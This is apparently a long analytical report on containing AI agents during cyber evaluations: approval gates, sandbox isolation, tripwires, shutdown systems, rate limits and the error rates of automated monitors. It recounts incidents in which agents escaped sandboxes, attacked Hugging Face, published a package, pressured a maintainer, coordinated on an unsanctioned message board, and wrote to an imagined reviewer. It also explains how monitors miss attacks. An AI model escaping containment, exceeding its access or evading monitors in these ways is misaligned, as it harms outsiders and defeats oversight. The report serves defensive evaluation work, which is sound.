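A two-minute pause before certain actions is a strong clue to an agent that someone is watching. This matters most when testers want to know how the agent behaves when it thinks it is unobserved. Some models already expect to be watched. In February, while training an early Claude Mythos model, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. Testers could make the pauses less informative by also delaying a random sample of harmless actions,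 though this would lengthen the runs.

### Authority tiers and widening gates

Supporters of approval gates often want controls to become stricter as agents gain more powers. Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, argued on the news site Common Dreams that an agent that summarises memos needs few controls, but that one that can run code, use credentials or contact outside systems should be isolated, strictly logged and required to get human approval for high-impact actions. He believes regulators can judge an agent's authority more easily than its intelligence, because whether it can reach a protected database is a yes-or-no question.

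The Irregular incidents are a problem for this argument. The agents could reach the internet, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew it, so a regulator who relied on their description would have put the evaluation in too low a tier. Authority is easy to judge only if someone tests what the agent can actually reach.

Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, recommends human approval for code changes and external communications. This would have covered the worst behaviour in AISI's evaluation, but requiring approval for every code change would delay much of the agent's work in an ordinary programming test. Security leaders quoted in IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) would automate reversible, high-volume tasks and keep human approval for high-risk actions.

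Sceptics expect people to exempt more and more actions from approval until the requirement means little. Figures from Anthropic support this. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each new rule spares the user an interruption immediately and does harm only if something goes wrong.

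Professional reviewers can make similar mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. *The Authority Gap*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, concludes that people should audit the rules and leave individual transactions to software.

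Claude Code's users, however, were writing rules for their own work and could change them in the middle of a task. Testers can prevent reviewers from doing this by letting only the person responsible for the evaluation widen the rules, and only between runs and with a second person's agreement. After each change, testers can plant a few requests that the gate should hold and check that it still does.

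### Approving the set-up before launch

A second person should approve the gate's rules before the first run, along with the network, the invented names and the tasks.

This person should test the network from inside the sandbox rather than rely on a description of it. A single request to a public website would have revealed the problem in Irregular's environment, but not the flaw in OpenAI's package server. To find flaws of that kind, Anthropic now asks its partners to have the tested model examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model works without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and must stop and report if it escapes.

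The second person should also check that invented names match no real organisation. Irregular recommends repeating this check before each run, because people register new domains all the time. An unused name can be dangerous too. The agent in the PyPI run found instructions to install a package that did not exist, which gave it the idea of publishing one under that name. Testers can use domain endings such as ".test", which nobody can register, but these make the simulation less realistic.

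Testers can confirm that agents can solve a task as intended by carrying out the intended solution in the final environment, following the exact prompt that the agents will receive. AISI are adding these checks after their faulty prompts made some tasks look impossible. Testers can't do this for tasks that nobody has solved, such as the 198 in ExploitGym. They could leave those tasks out, or run them with stricter rules because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around it.

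Two people spending two working days each on these checks would take 32 hours in total, about a tenth of the time the gate takes when it holds 1% of actions. Repairing an unsafe set-up can take much longer. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use internet tools. It then reviewed each workload individually, which greatly disrupted its research.

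An approval should lapse when anyone changes the model, the prompts or the network. AISI's decision to accept open internet access, for example, dated from a time when models were less capable.

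## Network limits, alarms, rate limits and shutdown

The person who approves the set-up decides what the sandbox may connect to. Firewalls and similar software can then enforce that decision on every request for 60 hours. They don't need a person to review each action, because they check where a request is going, not what the agent is trying to achieve. However, they will enforce a mistake in the set-up just as reliably.

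### Cutting the connection

The strictest limit is a sandbox with no route to any outside network. The model needs no connection of its own because Inspect sends the model's commands into the sandbox from outside. UK AISI warn that agents could target even this channel if they learn to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox.

This limit would have prevented all the attacks from Irregular's environment, including the name collision. In AISI's evaluation, it would have prevented all contact with outsiders, but AISI would have had to install the agents' tools beforehand.

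OpenAI's sandboxes already had no direct internet connection, but the agents got out through a service they were permitted to use. Testers therefore have to check every machine a sandbox can reach, and then every machine that those can reach, to find out whether it is isolated. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter design that OpenAI adopted after the attack on Hugging Face, in which breaking into one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent access rights.

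Under this design, an agent has to get through at least two barriers. If each barrier had a serious flaw in 5% of evaluations, and the flaws were independent, both would fail in 0.25%. But real barriers often fail for the same reason. For example, a second firewall would not have helped Irregular if the same misunderstanding had led someone to open both.

### Allow-lists and recorded websites

When a task needs material from outside, an allow-list can permit connections to listed destinations and block all others. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. An allow-list of download sites would have been enough for that, and it would have blocked the file-transfer service through which the agent contacted strangers.

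GitHub is the harder problem at AISI, because it hosts many of the tools that agents need but is also where the agent proposed its malicious code. An allow-list that included GitHub would have stopped the proposal only if it also limited what agents could do there, for example by allowing downloads but not logins or posts. A strict allow-list would probably also have blocked the agent's use of Tor, because Tor sends traffic through relay computers that testers would have no reason to list.

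In Irregular's environment, an allow-list that identified the fictional company by its domain name could have let the agent through to the real company with the same name. Listing the numerical addresses of the simulated machines instead would have avoided this. An allow-list would not have helped OpenAI, because the agents got out through a service that belonged on the list.

Testers can avoid live connections by copying the websites and software the tasks need, checking the copy, and storing it on a machine with no outside connection. With such a copy, AISI's agents could have read an open-source project's code but not contacted its maintainers, and the agent in the PyPI run could have downloaded packages but not published one. At OpenAI, an agent that took control of the machine holding the copy could not have reached the internet from it. The agent could still have left notes there for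 other agents, so testers should make the copy read-only or give each run its own.

A recorded copy takes work to prepare, and some tools will be missing. Testers can start with a few trial runs, see what the agents try to download, and add whatever is harmless. They can send later requests to the approval gate. If the agent in each of the example evaluation's 3,000 runs requested one missing tool, and a reviewer spent two minutes checking each request, the reviews would take 100 hours. They would probably take much less, because agents working on the same task often request the same tools.

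### Logs and tripwires

If testers allow some traffic from the sandbox to other networks, they can send it through a proxy, a server that forwards and records each request. Since traffic from every run goes through the same proxy, testers can find patterns in its log that no single transcript contains, such as 50 agents using one account. Unless testers set up the proxy to decrypt traffic, the log records where an encrypted request went but not its contents. Agents can also attack the proxy, so it needs the same protection as any other shared service.

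Logging an agent's connections doesn't block them, so testers can intervene only if someone reads the log during the run. At AISI, a proxy would have recorded the agent's contact with strangers from 25 July, and in the PyPI run it would have recorded the first connection to the internet at the 30th action. At OpenAI, a proxy for the sandboxes alone would have shown ordinary-looking requests to the package server, so testers would also have needed to log the server's own connections.

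A tripwire is an alarm set off by an event that should never occur in a proper run, which helps when nobody is reading the log. Network scanning is a poor trigger in a hacking test because agents have to do it. A successful connection to an unlisted destination, or any traffic to an anonymity network such as Tor, is a much better one.

Testers can also plant a fake password or key that no task requires in a place where agents have no reason to look. Any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. A fake key in the password store that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July could have revealed the theft when an agent tried it, but by then the agents had already attacked Hugging Face. One would probably have done nothing at AISI, where no agent tried to break into the institute's own systems.

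AISI's general traffic monitoring reacted only to the use of Tor, while an alarm on unlisted destinations could have gone off up to three days earlier. In the PyPI run, such an alarm could have gone off about 1,370 actions before the agent published the package. If testers are right that a sandbox is offline, the alarm will not go off, so it should create no extra work for them.

Agents often try to download things that aren't available, so an alarm for every blocked connection would produce the same flood of harmless alerts that security analysts complain about. But some blocked connections are informative. OpenAI's firewall blocked a direct connection on 9 July, more than a day before agents uploaded the first malicious file to Hugging Face. Testers could count blocked attempts and examine the runs with the most, while treating any successful connection as an emergency.

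### Automatic shutdown

If a tripwire only alerts a person, the run continues until that person acts. Software can stop the run immediately, but it can also fail. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a failure on 20 September. An agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

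A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent's escape to the internet seems to be such a breach, but this run continued for two hours past the 30-minute limit.

Testers can find such faults by setting off a tripwire on purpose and timing how long the run takes to stop. The Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends short-lived credentials that testers can quickly revoke. These precautions matter because, after the model stops, a scheduled job may keep running on the sandbox's machines and a stolen or borrowed password still works. AISI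 isolated the machines as well as ending the runs. If agents have set up a base on another company's servers, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face, the testers can't shut it down themselves.

The testers also have to decide how many runs to stop. If one agent uses a planted credential, stopping its run may be enough at first. If one agent reaches the internet from a sandbox that should be offline, the isolation has failed, probably for every run with the same set-up, so all 3,000 runs in the example evaluation should stop. Pausing them is better than deleting them, because the testers can resume them after a false alarm and investigators can examine the machines after a real one.

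Having one reviewer on duty to respond to alarms takes 60 hours of work, most of it waiting, compared with 300 hours for a gate that holds 1% of actions and 7,500 for approving every action. If the tripwires raised ten false alarms and each took half an hour to investigate, the reviewer would spend five hours on them.

### How much an agent can do before a halt

A simple rule gives the number of actions that agents can take before testers stop them:

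**actions before a halt = pace × delay**

The delay starts with the first harmful action and includes the time to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the runs. On the busiest day of the attack on Hugging Face, the agents took about 320 actions an hour. The table uses 300 actions an hour for a single attack and 15,000 for all the runs in the example evaluation combined.

| Delay | Actions in one attack | Actions in all runs |
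|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (OpenAI's new limit for carrying out a halt) | 3 | 146 |
| 30 minutes (OpenAI's limit for ruling out a false alarm) | 150 | 7,500 |
| 1 hour (AISI, from alarm to halt) | 300 | 15,000 |
| 2.5 hours (OpenAI in September, from alarm to halt) | 750 | 37,500 |
| 3 days (AISI, from the first activity to the alarm) | 21,600 | 900,000, the whole evaluation |

At AISI, up to 99% of the total delay came before the alarm, so halving the time from alarm to halt would have saved only half an hour out of three days. In OpenAI's September incident, most of the delay came after the alarm, so a faster halt would have shortened it greatly. If the halt had come 35 seconds after the alarm, nearly all the remaining delay would have been the 12 minutes before the alarm, enough time for 60 actions at five a minute.

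The rule counts actions, not harm. Three actions could be three failed logins, or they could include the upload of a malicious package.

### Rate limits

A shutdown system shortens the delay, while a rate limit lowers the pace by capping how many actions of one kind agents can take in a given time. If agents can make only 30 outside requests an hour, a one-hour delay allows 30 requests instead of 300. Testers should apply the limit to outside traffic but not to the simulated network, because slowing an agent's scans there would distort the result without protecting anyone.

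A rate limit on each run restrains a single agent that sends thousands of requests, for instance to guess a password, but does little against many agents acting together. The 17,600 actions against Hugging Face came from about 700 agents, an average of 25 each over four and a half days, or roughly one every four hours. Even on the busiest day, the average was 11 per agent. Some agents must have done far more than others, but a cap of one outside action an hour per run would not have affected the average attacker.

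A per-destination limit caps the total number of requests that all runs can send to one address. If all the actions against Hugging Face had gone directly from OpenAI's network, a cap of 50 an hour would have stretched the attack from four and a half days to more than two weeks. But the agents worked partly from other companies' servers, and OpenAI's software could not have counted requests sent from those servers.

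A limit across all runs covers agents that spread their requests over many destinations. If each run in the example evaluation needs three downloads, that makes 9,000 downloads in 60 hours, or 150 an hour. A total cap of 300 an hour would leave room for busy periods, but an attack that added 300 requests an hour would soon reach it. Harmless runs would then have to wait too, so reaching the total cap should set off an alarm. At OpenAI, a cap on requests to the package server could have alerted staff before the agents overloaded it on 4 July.

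Rate limits don't stop harm that takes only a few actions or is spread out over time. In the PyPI run, the agent published the package in a single step. AISI's agent needed only a few messages to put pressure on a maintainer, and it could have waited a day between them. If even one action of a certain kind is too many, the right approach is to block such actions or send them to a person for approval.

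### What AISI and OpenAI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a redesign of the evaluations and their environments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped with the work. AISI then resumed most of its evaluations, though it describes these changes as a first phase.

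Before July, open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests. In its incident report, AISI committed to build detailed network controls into its cyber ranges and to allow internet access only when there is a positive reason for it. It also said that containment in future designs should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. These changes address the two main weaknesses of the July evaluation, because agents will have fewer ways to reach outsiders and staff should learn sooner if they do.

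After its September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the gap at two independent layers, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

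OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a stronger form of containment, which it calls an "offline world", and applies it to internal evaluations as well as training. A sandbox restricts what the agent can do, a virtual machine separates it from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these three layers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The same kinds of failure led to the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's engineers had not found them all by inspection.

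OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the current system. OpenAI's models now test the containment continually, and monitoring software should stop a job automatically if a model reaches the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that one reason for stricter controls in research is that training involves many actions that no person looks at one by one. OpenAI therefore relies on containment and monitoring where approving each action would be impractical.

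OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central halt system that connects every research job that uses a model's output, including evaluations. After a person or software decides to stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. Control Room acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The servers regularly check whether a job still has permission to run and reuse the last answer for a short time, which causes most of the delay. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, output stops, so an agent could not keep running by disabling it, but an outage could interrupt a great deal of research.

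Control Room would probably have ended the September run within a minute of a decision to stop it, but it would not have changed the staff's decision on 27 June to let a run continue.

However often containment is tested, only weaker models will have tested it when a stronger model first runs inside it. In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR calls focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and will try hard to find holes if they have the same motives as those that attacked Hugging Face. She wants developers to train models that are not motivated to cheat on tests, and she wants common rules for all laboratories. That is a good argument against relying on containment alone, but nobody yet knows how to train such models reliably. In the meantime, a sealed network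 can stop an agent whatever its motives are.

OpenAI's offline rule applies only to research. Once OpenAI releases a model to its own staff, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and on monitoring.

### Whether cyber tests need the internet

Security companies have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that malware under study can't harm anyone outside. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some are now reconsidering. Irregular's chief executive Dan Lahav and others suggest that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Lahav argues that testers have to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure what a model can do. Federico Charosky, who founded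 the security company Quorum Cyber, thinks it is too late to go back, because models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not".

Charosky's argument is weak. Some tests reached the internet by accident, but that is a reason to fix them, and AISI and OpenAI have both moved towards tighter controls since he made his argument. Lahav's argument is stronger, even though Irregular sells such tests and its own misconfiguration caused several of the summer's attacks. A real attacker can search for a flaw announced that morning, rent a server in another country, and read what a company's employees post about their work. If a sandbox allows none of this, a dangerous model may look safer than it is, and its developer may release it with too few safeguards.

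With a recorded copy of the internet, an isolated agent can still read documentation, download tools and study published code. It can't open pages that nobody recorded, log in to most services, or find out about a flaw published after the recording. Testers can use software that answers emails or imitates a website to simulate some interactions, but simulated employees may be easier or harder to deceive than real ones. The agent may also notice missing pages and broken links and conclude that its actions have no consequences. If a flaw in the sandbox then gives it access to the real internet, it may treat a real company as part of the test, as happened in Irregular's environment.

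Isolation also helps measurement. The live internet changes, so two models tested a month apart face slightly different tests. Agents with internet access can also look for published solutions, and OpenAI believes that its agents attacked Hugging Face to find some. A recorded copy is the same for every model, and testers can leave the answers out.

Simulated targets can still separate strong models from weaker ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defences than an earlier one and no planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. A simulation can therefore be hard and realistic enough to be informative. This doesn't fully answer Lahav's objection, because a test that separates models may still miss an attack that depends on real people or the live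 internet.

The strongest reason for isolation is that a live test puts outsiders at risk without their agreement. At the rate seen in AISI's July evaluation, about 246 of 3,000 runs with open internet access would include an unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Better prompts and tighter controls would lower that number, but nobody has measured by how much.

Most of what cyber tests measure doesn't require live internet access, so testers can run most of an evaluation offline with recorded websites. They can then compare these results with a small number of runs that have controlled internet access, to see whether the agents do better. If only 20 of the 3,000 runs were live, people could approve every action in them in about 50 hours. The live runs would still need an allow-list, tripwires and a tested shutdown, because reviewers would miss some harmful requests.

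## Automated monitors that read every action

An automated monitor is software, usually built on another AI model, that reads an agent's actions and raises an alert when one looks harmful. Unlike a firewall, it can take account of what the agent is trying to achieve. It can read all 900,000 actions in the example evaluation. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. But harmful actions are so rare that even an accurate monitor can raise hundreds of false alarms for each real one, and people then have to sort the real alarms from the false ones.

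### What a monitor reads

A monitor can read the agent's task, its actions, the results of those actions and the reasoning it writes before acting. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), language models that review actions, reasoning or both are a common addition to ordinary security and network monitoring.

Reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that read only actions. Anthropic nevertheless keeps Claude's reasoning from the model that checks requests in Claude Code. The PyPI run shows the risk of sharing reasoning with a monitor. The agent wrongly believed that everything was simulated, and its reasoning misled a monitor that read it. Reading the reasoning makes it easier to catch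 an agent that knows it is breaking the rules, but a monitor can miss the problem when the agent has convinced itself that it isn't breaking them.

Anthropic therefore considers the two kinds of monitor complementary. Testers can run both and respond to an alert from either. If the two raise false alarms independently, running both will produce nearly twice as many as running one.

Some monitors read signals from inside the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, in order: activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal calculations; a model that reviews the agent's work; an agent that investigates; and an automated investigation. People respond after the last layer. Outside testers who can use a model only through its developer's online service usually can't run probes.

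A monitor that reads each run separately can miss what agents do together. When Claude hands part of a task to another agent, that agent receives the assignment as if it came from the user, so Anthropic checks the assignment at the handover. Anthropic also checks the second agent's full record when the work comes back. These checks cover only official handovers. OpenAI's agents assigned work to one another on a message board that nobody had set up for them, so testers also need to compare runs.

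### From a record to a decision

The check in Claude Code first lets through actions that fixed rules treat as safe, such as reading a file. A model then examines the rest in two stages. In the fast stage, it decides whether to block the action without reasoning first, under instructions to block when in doubt. It moves to the second stage only if it decides to block. There it examines the same record again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides. Most actions pass the fast stage, so only a few need the slower and more expensive reasoning.

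The model's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, some exceptions, and a description of which websites, storage and services belong to the user. An evaluator could adapt this description to list the simulated network and the attacks that the task permits.

Other monitors give a score. Anthropic had a model rate the harm in past coding sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also rated, on a separate scale, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. An evaluation needs similar judgments of how much harm an action could do and whether the task permits it.

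Testers then choose a threshold, the score at which the monitor raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but produces more false alarms. To reduce both kinds of error, testers need to improve the monitor or give it better information.

They also choose what happens after an alert. If the monitor reads each action before it runs, software can hold the action and pause the run until a person decides. This can prevent the harm, but every false alarm interrupts the agent unnecessarily. If the alert only notifies a person and the run continues, an agent working at 300 actions an hour will take another 25 actions during a five-minute response. A sensible compromise is to pause the run when an action could affect outsiders, and let it continue after other alerts while someone investigates.

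When its monitor flags an action, Claude Code first blocks the action and lets Claude look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

### Why testers prefer a separate, trusted model

If testers ask an agent well into a run whether its actions are safe, it may no longer be able to judge this well. In the PyPI case, copies of Mythos 5 without the run's history recognised signs of a real system far more often than the agent did.

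A fresh copy of the agent has the same training, so it may share the agent's blind spots. If the agent has learned to deceive its operators, the copy may have too. A trusted monitor avoids some of this risk because its developers built it on a model they believe won't mislead them, either because they consider it too weak or because they have tested it thoroughly. A smaller model can also be much cheaper to run on 900,000 actions.

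A weaker model used as a monitor may not understand what a stronger model is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor improved when it had more computing time, and that it gained more from the extra time if it could also read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped. These results suggest that testers can make up for part of the difference in ability. Research on AI control, which studies how to safely use models that might be untrustworthy, suggests that a weaker trusted model can direct people's limited attention to the most suspicious actions, though less reliably as the monitored model becomes more capable.

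Developers often use strong models as monitors. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that these monitors are often developers' own internal models. They want independent evaluators to work inside the companies and test six claims about the monitors, including that they cover every setting where agents work, would detect an agent acting on its own, and can be trusted. Their proposal is about agents that companies use internally, but the same checks would suit monitors used during evaluations.

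### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 20 of the 900,000 actions in the example evaluation are harmful. The monitor misses 20% of harmful actions and flags 0.5% of harmless ones, so it catches 16 harmful actions, misses four, and raises about 4,500 false alarms. Only about one alert in 280 is for a harmful action.

The general formula is:

**share of alerts that are real = harmful actions caught ÷ (harmful actions caught + false alarms)**

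If a person spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing the alerts takes about 376 hours, or more than six reviewer seats. That is one-twentieth of the work of approving every action, but somewhat more than the 300 hours needed for an approval gate that holds 1% of actions. If the false alarms are independent, about 78% of runs will have at least one, so pausing a run at every alert would interrupt most of them.

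At five minutes per alert, one seat can handle 720 alerts in 60 hours. To stay within that limit, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate near 0.08%, about a sixth of the assumed rate. At that rate, the reviewer would still be busy all the time and a queue would form. Keeping the reviewer busy only half the time would require a rate of about 0.04%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that detects network break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is. Axelsson concluded that when attacks are rare, false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does. In the example evaluation, if the monitor caught all 20 harmful actions instead of 16 but had the same false-alarm rate, only one alert in 226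 would be real.

The same monitor would be much more useful where harm is more common. At the rate estimated for AISI's July evaluation, 19 harmful actions in about 36,600, it would have caught about 15 and raised 183 false alarms. About one alert in 13 would have been real, and the whole task would have taken less than 17 hours. Testers therefore can't judge how useful a monitor will be from its error rates alone.

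Fatigue makes the problem worse. A reviewer who has dismissed 200 false alarms in a row may also dismiss the next alert, even if it is real. If reviewers recognised 70% of the real alerts, they would act on only 11 of the 20 harmful actions.

Testers can reduce the work by counting alerts for each run. If false alarms are independent, only about 13 of the 3,000 runs will have six or more, and reading those for half an hour each would take less than seven hours. A sustained attack like the one at AISI, where most of the 19 actions belonged to one agent's campaign, would probably stand out. In practice, though, false alarms cluster, because an agent with a strange but legitimate approach may set off the monitor repeatedly. Harm done in a single action would also be hard to find among the other runs with one alert, so some kinds of action need an immediate response regardless of the run's alert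 count.

### Measured error rates

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures for a monitor in everyday use. It measured how often the check in Claude Code raised false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It also tested the check on two sets of dangerous actions, one of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted and one of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

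The fast stage flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. For the artificial attempts, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. This error is worrying in a cyber evaluation, where the agent's instructions are to attack and a monitor may easily mistake part of them for permission.

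Anthropic reported better results in August. In the experiment with professional testers, where the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, it performed equally well however long the session lasted. Apollo Research then spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the check, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

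There is also some evidence from ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June, seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of those with the automated check and 6.3% of those where people approved the requests. Users chose their own settings, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

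BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test with much less favourable results. The test used 128 scenarios with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which agents took 253 actions in valid sessions. The check stopped only 27 of the 142 actions that went too far, a miss rate of 81%. It also stopped 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, a false-alarm rate of 19.8%.

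This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because the tests used very different actions. The results also differ partly because the model didn't check every action. The published figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions were of kinds that Claude Code allows without sending them to the model. Of the actions the model did check, it missed 70%. Testers who want a monitor to read every action should therefore be wary of copying exemptions designed for everyday programming.

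The table applies these error rates to the example evaluation, again with 20 harmful actions and five minutes per alert.

| Error rates | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Alerts per real one | Hours | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed above (20% misses, 0.5% false alarms) | 16 | 4,500 | 280 | 376 | 6.3 |
| Anthropic, fast stage only | 19 | 76,500 | 4,100 | 6,377 | 106 |
| Anthropic, both stages | 17 | 3,600 | 220 | 301 | 5.0 |
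| Stress test summarised by BestHub | 4 | 178,200 | 47,000 | 14,850 | 248 |

At the stress test's rates, sorting the alerts would take twice as long as approving every action at 30 seconds each, and the monitor would catch only a fifth of the harmful actions. An evaluation is unlikely to match any of these rows exactly. But plausible error rates lead to anything from five seats to nearly 250, so testers need to measure the false-alarm rate on their own tasks before they decide how many people to employ.

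Adding another stage could reduce the alerts to a manageable number. Anthropic's second stage dismissed about 95% of the false alarms from the fast stage and about 11% of the correct alerts. If another stage did equally well on the 4,500 false alarms and 16 correct alerts in the example, about 210 false alarms and 14 correct alerts would remain. One alert in 16 would be real, and people could deal with all of them in 19 hours. OpenAI's investigative layers may work in a similar way. However, the false alarms that survive two stages are probably the most convincing, so a third stage may not remove as large a share.

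A monitor's mistakes also differ from a person's. If a monitor had an independent 80% chance of catching each step of a ten-step attack, it would almost certainly catch at least one. But a monitor that accepts a false premise at the first step is likely to accept it at the later steps too, and in every run where the same situation arises. Testers therefore can't use a monitor's miss rate for single actions to predict how many attacks it will miss.

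The choice of test cases matters as much. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. A published miss rate therefore means little without a description of the attacks tested.

### Models as judges in the joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by bodies from eight countries and the European Commission, compared AI judges with people. Two models acted as agents and two others judged them. The tasks, in nine languages, concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the agents used simulated tools so that they could do no real harm. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, while others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions.

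Each judge read the task, the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results, then gave a pass or a fail. Human annotators judged the same records. The researchers measured the discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a judge and the annotators disagreed, excluding tasks the annotators could not assess.

A discrepancy rate is a useful check on a judge but a poor measure of a monitor, because it combines misses with false alarms. Software that never raised an alert would be worthless as a monitor, yet in the example evaluation it would disagree with a perfect annotator on only 20 of 900,000 actions, or 0.002%. Some fails in the exercise were also unrelated to danger, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless task.

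Human agreement is also an imperfect standard, because the annotators could consult the judges' verdicts, and automation bias may have made them agree more often than they would have on their own. To measure a monitor's misses and false alarms, testers should have people label the records without seeing the monitor's answers, and report the two rates separately.

### Permitted attacks and real ones

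Irregular found that ordinary detectors flag most of the attacks that a cyber evaluation permits, which makes these evaluations unusually hard to monitor. If a detector flagged half of the 900,000 actions in the example evaluation, sorting the alerts would take 37,500 hours, five times as long as approving every action.

In the web-shop task, the agent breaks in by typing a stray quotation mark into a login form. Typing the same text into a real company's form would be a crime. The two cases differ in the target and in what the task allows, but a detector that looks for this kind of attack will flag both. If it has learned to ignore the attack during tests, it will also miss the real one.

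Irregular concludes that a monitor must account for the context of the evaluation and the design of the particular task. The monitor needs the addresses of the simulated machines, the permitted methods and the network's intended boundaries so that it can look for attacks on the wrong target rather than for any attack. Agents also try unexpected things, so testers can't write a complete list of legitimate actions in advance.

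A monitor given the wrong context can be wrong with high confidence. In the name collision, a monitor given only the company's name might have mistaken the real domain for the intended target. If its instructions had also included the statement in Anthropic's prompt that the machines were offline, it would have had another reason to treat the attack as simulated. The monitor's list of addresses, like a human reviewer's, should therefore come from the live network.

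At Irregular's incident rate, most evaluations of 3,000 runs would contain no incident, so reviewers using the monitor assumed above would usually investigate 4,500 alerts and find nothing. A monitor that reads only the last few actions may also have too little information to recognise an incident that begins hundreds of steps into a run.

Irregular says manual review of the logs is necessary but not enough, because of their volume. Since the incidents, it has begun to expand that review considerably. It is also setting up a team to challenge its own assumptions about security and containment. That team could catch errors in the information testers give a monitor.

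### What OpenAI's estimate can show

OpenAI estimates that if its current monitor had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been about nine days before the alarm that led staff to stop the runs.

The estimate is good evidence that the transcripts contained warning signs and that software can now recognise them. It makes the lack of monitoring look like a serious omission. But OpenAI developed its current monitor knowing how the attack had unfolded, and detectors are usually easier to build for attacks people have already studied. We can't infer from the result how well the monitor would recognise a different attack.

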